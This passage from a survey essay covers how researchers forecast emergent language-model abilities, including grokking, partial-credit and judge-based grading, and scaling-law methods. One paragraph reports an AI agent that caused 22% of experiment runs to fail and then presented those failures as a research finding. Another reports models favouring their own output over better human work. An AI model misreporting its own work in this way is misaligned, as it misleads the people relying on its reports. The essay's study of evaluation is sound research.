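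Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the trained network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the result, using five frequencies at once. Performance fell to chance when they removed those five frequencies from the network's calculations, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

This let them split the network's performance into two parts throughout training. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the general method works. "Excluded loss" is the loss when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how far the network can get by memorising. Both changed steadily well before test accuracy rose. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method, and finally cleared away what it had memorised, because training penalised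 large weights. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, when the general method was already in place.

These results concern training time in tiny networks, so they don't show that the same happens as language models get larger. Du and colleagues suggest a link between grokking and their loss threshold, since a model might master one pattern, such as addition, while still learning the corpus as a whole. But they repeated only a small part of their training text, so their models had little chance to memorise first and generalise later.

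Such progress measures are also hard to use for forecasting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, people typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, so their measures explain a jump only after it has happened. To forecast one, researchers would need to recognise a mechanism while it is still forming, perhaps by studying another model that already has it.

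### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that this question can be settled only by looking inside the network. They use "emergence" as in the study of complex systems, where it means that a simpler description of a system becomes available. In that description, a few higher-level quantities are enough to predict the system's behaviour, and the details beneath them can be ignored. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without following any molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden.

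To call a language model's ability emergent, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that the network has formed compact internal quantities of this kind and uses them for the task. A good score isn't enough, even if it rose steeply. They stress that language models absorb an enormous amount of structure from human text, so training may have installed an ability piece by piece. A program that runs only once its last line is in place also goes from failure to success in one step, and they don't consider that emergent.

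In some cases, this standard leads to the opposite conclusion from the shape of the curve. Gu and colleagues' biographies produced one of the sharpest transitions under a continuous metric, but the facts were random, so the network had no pattern to compress. Storing them gave it more content but no new way of organising it. Nanda and colleagues' network meets much of the standard. A formula with the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores, and this would be equally strong evidence if test accuracy had risen slowly.

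For large language models, the evidence is much weaker. One candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Later work described this apparent representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network relies on it weak. The example also involved no scaling, so even a confirmed result would provide little evidence about jumps between model sizes. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete in every case they reviewed.

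Their demand is useful for working out what a model has learned. A test score may not distinguish a compact method for addition, which should work on numbers the model has never seen, from memorised sums, which won't. The demand is much less useful for forecasting. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to write a working cyberattack needs a predicted date or scale for that ability, and the answer matters just as much if the ability rests on many memorised tricks. Such an ability would be emergent under the 2022 definition if nobody could have predicted it, but it might never be emergent under Krakauer and colleagues' definition.

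## Partial credit and errors of meaning

Partial-credit and continuous metrics can help show whether a jump is real, but only if they reward the right thing. Most partial-credit metrics for free-form answers measure how closely an answer resembles a reference. An answer can resemble the reference but differ in meaning, so scores can rise steadily from one model to the next while the answers become no more useful.

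### One wrong digit

Berti and colleagues raise this objection to token edit distance, the metric Schaeffer and colleagues used to get smooth curves on arithmetic. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000.

Numerical distance, the gap between the answer and the correct number, would catch this error. It has a blind spot of its own, as other wrong answers to the same sum show:

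| Answer | Wrong digits | Numerical error | How a model might get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9725 | 1 | 1 | A slip in the last digit |
| 9624 | 1 | 100 | A missed carry |
| 2724 | 1 | 7,000 | A wrong first digit |
| 9700 | 2 | 24 | Rounding to 4200 + 5500 |

Scoring by digit gives the first three answers equal credit. Numerical distance ranks the rounded answer above the one with a missed carry, so a model could improve its score by getting better at estimating, without learning to carry. Numerical distance is also meaningless for phone numbers and serial numbers.

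Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' output improved gradually token by token. Edit distance is a reasonable measure of that, but a poor measure of skill at addition. A model can reduce its edit distance by learning that two four-digit numbers add up to a number of four or five digits, or by guessing the first digit from the size of the numbers. A smooth curve could therefore come from several small skills that models learn one after another, even if they learn to carry late and abruptly.

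### Sentences that look alike

Suppose the reference answer is "The bridge is not safe for trucks". One model omits "not" and outputs "The bridge is safe for trucks". Another outputs "Lorries crossing the bridge are in danger", which is correct.

Of the word-overlap metrics that Wei and colleagues used in 2022, BLEU concentrates on how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE on how much of the reference appears in the output. A simple version that balances the two is

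$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in output} + \text{words in reference}}$$

The dangerous answer shares six words with the reference and scores 12/13, or 0.92. The correct paraphrase shares only "the" and "bridge" and scores 4/14, or 0.29.

Word-overlap metrics catch answers that are off topic or leave out an important name. But Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that these metrics ignore synonyms and give connecting words as much weight as the few words that carry most of the meaning. They cite several studies in which the metrics correlated poorly with human judgements of factual accuracy.

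BERTScore can match synonyms such as "lorries" and "trucks". It uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its context, and compares the vectors from the two texts. However, Malin and colleagues warn that two sentences can get very similar vectors just because they are about the same subject. A wrong date or a missing "not" changes the score little. BLEURT is trained on human ratings, so it can learn that a missing "not" matters, but only if its training examples show this.

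Another approach is to break both texts into facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and count how many agree. This catches swapped names and gives partial credit in a unit that people understand. It fails when the program extracts the facts wrongly, and Malin and colleagues note that it handles implied facts poorly. In the studies they reviewed, grading by a language model usually correlated best with human judgement.

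### Matching an answer to a reference

The easiest job for such a grader is to compare an answer with a reference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models write answers to multiple-choice questions without seeing the options. A second model, the matcher, saw the question and decided whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. Models can do this even when the wording differs, as in *CLEV* (2025), for example, where they recognised "Salma Hayek" and "Salma Hayek Pinault" as the same person.

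Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance. If A is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected from chance alone, then

$$\pi = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random agree 82% of the time, but their π is 0. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1.

One test used hard problems from the MATH benchmark, where a rule-based program can check the answers. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the same model against that program:

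| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |

Without the reference answer, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 graded these problems much less accurately than a tiny model that had it. Most of the difficulty in grading them is evidently knowing the answer. Multiple choice did worst of the four methods because models often picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without options.

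Chandak and colleagues graded by hand 800 responses to questions with answers in ordinary language. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. When strong models judged without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

These results apply to questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions because they were too vague without the answer options or had several good answers. They also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

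Numbers with units can also cause grading errors. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three older models, which graded answers to GSM8K maths problems with the reference answer supplied. Gemma-2-27b had a 15% false positive rate and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had no false positives and a 10% false negative rate. All the errors involved units. On a general knowledge test, Gemma's false positive rate was 4%, so an error rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another.

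### Model judges and rubrics

A report or a piece of medical advice has no single reference answer. Evaluators often give a model judge a rubric (a list of criteria) and score the answer by the share of criteria it meets. Others show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Either way, the judge has to detect errors without a reference answer to compare against.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted error: an invented fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. On the full set, most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most measures. On 139 harder pairs, overall accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where guessing would give 50%.

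On the harder pairs, a good average could also hide a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spotted the invented fact 81% of the time but the missing qualification only 37%. None of the seven judges did clearly better than chance on missing qualifications, although there were only 30 such pairs. To a judge, an answer that leaves out "unless the patient is pregnant" may simply seem clearer. All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

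Judges' verdicts also depend on things unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted a judge as right only if it chose the better answer both times. On the harder pairs, judges did this 39% to 71% of the time. They also found that on a version of an existing benchmark designed to exploit judges' biases, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47 points lower on average than on the original, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points lower. *CLEV* also found that judges sometimes overrate long, fluent answers and underrate short correct ones.

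Two judges can err in opposite directions on the same test. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark that tests memory for facts about users, 77% of the pass-or-fail errors DeepSeek-R1 made as a judge were too generous, while 64% of those made by POLLUX, a Russian judge, were too strict. A published curve can therefore be higher or lower depending on which judge graded the answers.

A detailed rubric helps, but judges don't always apply it as written. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, concludes that they tend to imitate what scoring looks like and don't reliably follow the criteria as rules. It also warns that a judge may miss errors from models of its own family because it shares their gaps in knowledge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that judges also give some criteria more weight than others without being told to.

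Criteria that involve counting make judges more consistent. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric to use such criteria, which cut the spread of scores among strong judges by 85% but barely improved a weak judge. Even strong judges that agree may be counting the wrong thing. For example, the number of sources in a report is easy to count but is weak evidence of whether the report is right.

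### Grading the steps

In mathematics, graders often give points for each correct step. This rewards a student who sets up a problem well but makes a mistake at the end, and it can catch faulty reasoning behind a correct result. The grader must also follow an argument that may look nothing like the reference solution.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four model judges 224 exam solutions by high-school students, along with reference solutions and marking schemes. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score exactly on 38% of the solutions and was off by two points or more on 26%. When a second human regraded 50 of the solutions, the two humans gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points.

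Mao and colleagues then examined the 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the judge misjudged how severely to treat an error, often giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In such cases partial credit measures how plausible a solution looks, so a model could gain points by writing more plausible solutions without solving more problems.

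The same judges did better on solutions written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro's exact agreement with the expert rose from 38% to 68%, though its score still differed from the expert's by two points or more on 13% of solutions. This result is more relevant to evaluating models, but the models wrote these solutions under instructions to imitate a student, so it may not carry over to the long arguments of current systems.

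### Unit tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network that contains a loop. This task has endless correct answers, so comparing an answer with a reference is pointless, but a program can easily check whether the network contains a loop.

Unit tests do this for computer code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Any working method passes, and good style earns no credit. They miss errors on inputs that nobody tried. A program that calls every year divisible by four a leap year is wrong for only three years in every 400, such as 1900. A test with 20 randomly chosen years would miss the mistake 86% of the time.

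The share of tests passed is often a bad form of partial credit. A leap-year checker that always answers "not a leap year" would pass about 76% of random tests, because 303 of every 400 years are not leap years.

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter. They verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a persuasive style can't hide a gap. But someone has to translate the original problem into that language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. If the translation omits a condition, the formal statement may be much easier to prove than the intended theorem. Checkers don't offer useful partial credit either, because the one step missing from a proof with 99 valid steps may contain the idea that made the problem hard.

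### Human experts

Researchers still usually judge other graders against people, who can recognise an unexpected solution or notice that a polished report answers the wrong question. But people are slow. Chandak and colleagues' graders spent more than a minute on each short answer, even with the reference answer in front of them.

Human grades are more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. The graders of student mathematics agreed well because they had a marking scheme. For emotional support, Huang and colleagues estimate that the correlation between human raters can reach only about 0.45, and they report that people, like models, favour longer answers. A panel of five model judges was more consistent, but its grades could still be wrong because the judges may share the same mistakes.

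Expert grading can reveal differences that benchmarks miss. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria for human employees on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for their successors, which roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark performance. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

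Neither model met the employee standard on any task, so an all-or-nothing score would have been zero for both. The difference between them appears only because Epoch gave partial credit. The gap may not be precise, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade themselves.

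### How grader error bends a scaling curve

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use q₁ for the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ for the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Here q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.90. If the true accuracy is θ, the grader will on average report

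$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = 0.10 + 0.85\,\theta$$

Now take four models, each with ten times the accuracy of the last, and add a model that always fails and one that usually succeeds:

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 0.02% | 10.0% |
| 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 2% | 11.7% |
| 20% | 27.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% |

The four models' true accuracies would form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the reported scores stay near 10% and then climb. Wrongly accepted answers hide the early progress, much as a short test would, and the flat stretch looks like the chance level of a multiple-choice test. Above a true accuracy of 67%, the reported score is too low rather than too high.

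The grader's errors do less damage on a linear axis. The formula scales the whole curve by 0.85, so a grader with constant error rates can't create or remove a bend.

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A reported 11.7% becomes (0.117 − 0.10)/0.85, or 2%. To find q₀ and q₁, someone has to grade a sample of answers by hand, and the uncertainty in that sample carries over to the result. With n test answers, and m₀ wrong and m₁ correct answers in the hand-graded sample, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

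$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 200 test answers and 200 hand-graded answers of each kind, the standard error of the corrected 2% is 3.6 points. The correction removes the bias on average, but the result is too imprecise to show whether this model has the ability at all. More test questions would help only up to a point, because the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts would still be uncertain by about two points, more than the 1.7 points that separate this model from one that gets every answer wrong.

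The correction also assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same for every model on the curve. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when a new model gets more answers right, provided the grader treats correct and wrong answers as before. But a stronger model may make more persuasive mistakes. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 20%, and the grader accepts 10% of the smaller model's wrong answers but 30% of the larger one's. The reported scores are 27% and 43%. If the evaluator measured the error rates on the smaller model, the corrected scores are 20% and 39%. The curve then shows accuracy almost doubling, although the only change is that the wrong answers are more persuasive.

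*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. The paper measures a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the judge Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could produce the wrong ranking with high confidence.

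The correction also divides by J, so a worse judge magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it. For a scaling curve, that means grading a sample by hand at every model size, including the largest models, where checking answers is hardest.

### When part of an answer is worth something

Partial credit is meaningful when the parts have value on their own. A reviewer who finds seven of ten bugs has saved someone work, and a temperature forecast that is off by one degree is more useful than one off by ten. In such cases, people care about the partial score itself.

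Partial credit is misleading when one mistake spoils the whole. An account number with one wrong digit might score 90%, but the payment would not reach the right account. In many professional tasks, a failure is less serious because a person can repair the work, but someone first has to find the mistakes. Epoch's researchers say they would have rejected or revised the work on every task in the October study if a human had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reader who missed this error would have drawn a false conclusion from a report that met many of the task's criteria.

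The gap between partial and full success can be large. By the product rule, a model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 84% of the time will meet all 20 on only 3% of tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar gap on a test of long office projects. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

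The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. A client can interpret that rate directly, but an agent that improved from hopeless to nearly acceptable on every project would still score zero.

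Partial credit would show that progress, but Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier criteria first. For example, suggesting a promising research direction is easier than designing an experiment to test it. To use such a score as a warning, a developer would have to show that models earning more partial credit go on to complete more tasks.

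## Predicting hard scores from smoother measures

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei objected that no one had shown that a smooth metric could predict a hard score. As a test, Wei asked whether someone who knew the loss and accuracy of several small models could forecast a large model's loss and then convert it into an exact-match score. Researchers had hardly studied how well such a forecast could predict when accuracy would rise, even if a steadily improving loss might suggest that it eventually would.

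To pass this test, a forecast must use results from models that can't yet do the task to predict the scale at which the hard score will rise. This is much harder than predicting how far a score will climb once it has started rising, and some of the best-known successful forecasts predicted only that later climb.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

People now call the procedure that Wei sketched the two-stage method. The first stage fits an ordinary scaling law to the loss ℓ on the correct answers. The second fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns this loss into accuracy:

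$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here ℓ₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness of the sigmoid. The forecaster uses the scaling law to predict a planned model's loss from its compute, then uses the sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts the history of the two-stage method. Meta used it for Llama 3, linking the two stages through the loss on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. The research institute AI2 reduced the compute it needs with "model ladders", sets of small models used to predict the performance of a larger one. The ladders work for multiple-choice tests, where the evaluator can read off the probability of each option. The choice of loss is less obvious for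 a coding test, where many different programs are correct.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval performance more directly, by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on its problems, using models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is probably the most famous forecast of a hard score, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average can be computed only over problems that the small models sometimes solve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, therefore classify it as a forecast for abilities that had already emerged.

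The first stage can be very accurate. The Marin team trained the Delphi family of models with one recipe, using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to the model card for one of them, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a pre-registered forecast of the largest model's final loss was within 0.2% of the actual value and took 1/300 of the compute used to train that model.

The second stage is unreliable when the available scores are all near zero, because almost any sigmoid that hasn't risen yet will fit them. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted both stages to the smaller Delphi models and forecast the larger ones' accuracy on GSM8K. The forecast was essentially a flat line at zero, which was 16 to 24 percentage points too low.

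Marin avoids this problem by fitting the second stage to outside models that can already do the task. When van Adrichem and colleagues did the same with eleven such models, the sigmoid fitted well, but small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.1. Near the middle of that rise, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the accuracy forecast by 11 percentage points. A developer whose next model will be better than every public one also has no outside models to fit the curve to.

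### How many tasks follow a simple law

Even where small models score above chance, the link between loss and accuracy can be irregular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined another team's published results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that were close to linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to follow or rose sharply after a flat stretch.

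*Small-Scale Experiments* is one of the later works that cite the 39% as the share of tasks that scale reliably. This slightly overinterprets the figure. Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by how well a curve fitted existing scores, which isn't the same as forecasting a held-out model's score and measuring the error. They also count a task as irregular if it improves sharply after a flat stretch, although a sigmoid might describe it well. Their result still shows that one can't assume a new task will follow the simple law.

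They also found that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion, which may matter more to a forecaster than their other finding. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one training corpus looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. Small differences in the test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but an irregular one in those of another team, which offered fewer answer options.

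*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that carefully chosen metrics reduce such irregularity but don't eliminate it. On multiple-choice tests, some of it comes from the wrong options, whose probabilities don't follow compute closely. The paper also reports that loss predicts ability well as long as the training data stays the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. That is a serious restriction, because developers often change their data between models.

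### A direct law for scores above chance

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, left out the loss altogether and fitted accuracy Q straight to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

A four-option score of 40% becomes 0.2, for example.

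They say they have no explanation for the law, but it has the same form as the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact match, with compute in place of parameters. If a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 5% to 20%, the law predicts 42% after the next tenfold increase and 63% after the one after that. Someone who has measured the start of the rise may therefore be able to predict its steepest part.

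The evidence is solid by the standards of this literature, with 130 training runs, models of up to 17 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, from 0.5 on SciQ, a science question benchmark, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct law and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. The researchers attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to its second stage magnifying mistakes from the first.

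But the fit uses only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. A task on which every small model scores 2% would contribute no data. The law therefore predicts how an ability grows after its onset, but not when the onset will come. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

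PassUntil uses repeated sampling to measure low scores more precisely, which allows the curve to be extended downwards. This works only if the low scores lie on the same curve as the higher ones, and some of the PassUntil results did not.

The law also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast based on those models would not have shown what the same compute could achieve with better data.

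### Ranking models by how they read a solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They had each model read a worked solution and measured its predictions at every token, including whether the actual next token was in the model's top five, where it ranked, and how uncertain the prediction was. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxies for ability from a single reading.

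They then ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They used a formula that combined the 80 proxies, training it on four of the benchmarks and testing it on the other two, over many splits. The formula's ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was only 0.36.

The solutions alone don't explain this gap. An earlier method, rBridge, also uses solutions, and weights the loss at each token by the probability that the model that generated the solution gave that token. It reached 0.33, no better than the loss on web text. The best single proxy reached 0.54, so much of the gain came from learning which proxies to combine, using benchmarks with known scores. Three other language models generated the "expert" solutions in this experiment.

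The result was less encouraging for models that almost always fail. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and ranked them by their loss on the reference solutions. The ranking was no better than chance.

A ranking is enough for some decisions. Patel and colleagues correctly predicted which of two training corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model in more than 85% of cases, using tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. Three models that score 1%, 2% and 3% have the same ranking as three that score 1%, 2% and 60%. Finding out whether the third model can do the task requires converting the proxy into a score, which brings back the problem of the second stage.

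### Forecasts within a training run

Patel and colleagues attempted this conversion in a separate experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and forecast its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Across ten multiple-choice tests, forecasts from the proxy were typically off by 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and its advantage on average comes from avoiding very large misses. None of the ten was a hard reasoning test, so this result and the correlation of 0.81 concern different kinds of task.

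*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast accuracy. The network takes a model's accuracy over the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts accuracy for the rest of training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual sigmoid, even though the sigmoid was given the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time, which is unusually well calibrated for this field.

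These methods can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but only after it has begun, and they mostly follow scores that are already changing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer to Wei's question because it predicts when something new will appear. It uses an earlier sign inside the network to predict when each run will develop an induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The method passed a blind test with criteria fixed in advance. It also raised no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had prevented from acquiring the ability, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. Researchers understand induction heads unusually well, however, and nobody has a comparable internal sign for a skill such as hacking.

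Because of chance differences between training runs, a forecast for a model near the threshold can only give the probability that it will have a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models trained from ten random seeds at each of several sizes. Only some of the smallest models learned a simple repetition task, while all ten learned it at each size from 160 million parameters up. Models of the same size also learned it at different points in training.

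### Bringing the onset forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the onset of an ability, the point at which it first appears. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models. More examples shifted the onset further. By measuring this shift, they could estimate where the onset would be with hardly any examples, as when an ordinary model is given a few solved problems in its prompt.

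They described each scaling curve as a flat line that bends upwards at a loss E:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0)+B$$

The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D, with fitted constants k, a and c:

$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{a} + c$$

Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

Snell and colleagues tested it on OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very near chance on four benchmarks, while the two larger models scored above chance by the end of training. Using only the small model, they predicted the position of the bend to within 0.1 nats on all four (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work. On MMLU it worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to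 beat chance had needed, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, it needed only about two times less.

Counting a forecast as successful when it is within 0.1 nats is generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues equated 0.15 nats with the difference between a LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters and one with 325 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of nearly three in model size, which would use up most of the warning time the forecast provides. Many of their errors were much smaller.

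The other experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all three LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2%. The predicted onset was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

This is a partial answer to Wei. The forecast is made before the onset and predicts where it will come, but not how high the score will go afterwards. Snell and colleagues compare their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4 and conclude that high-stakes decisions may need much more warning. Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the fourfold result in its discussion of forecasting emergence.

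### Making the test easier with hints

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues came closest to what Wei asked for. They made the test easier rather than improving the model, as Snell and colleagues did. They showed the model part of a worked solution, without the final answer, and measured how accuracy rose with the size of the hint. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near the floor on GSM8K until 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

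A bigger hint turned out to have much the same effect as more compute. They therefore fitted a single formula to all the models and all the hint levels H:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\bigl(F,\; L + (U-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, F is the floor score before the onset, and L and U are the lower and upper ends of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute equivalent to one unit of hint.

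A hint helps the forecast only if stronger models make better use of it. A test of this used a useless hint that gives the model the correct answer with probability H, so accuracy becomes H + (1 − H) times the original accuracy. Two models that both start at zero then have the same accuracy at every H, however different they are, and the forecast is no better than without the hint.

The best forecasts used a different kind of help, which added a stronger "teacher" model's next-token predictions, weighted by H, to those of the model under test. The teacher had access to the solution. Fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

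This is a thousandfold extrapolation from models that scored 2% or less. Wei and Schaeffer's team both looked for an early signal in softer metrics, whereas this method keeps the hard metric and gets its early signal by adding hints that make the question easier.

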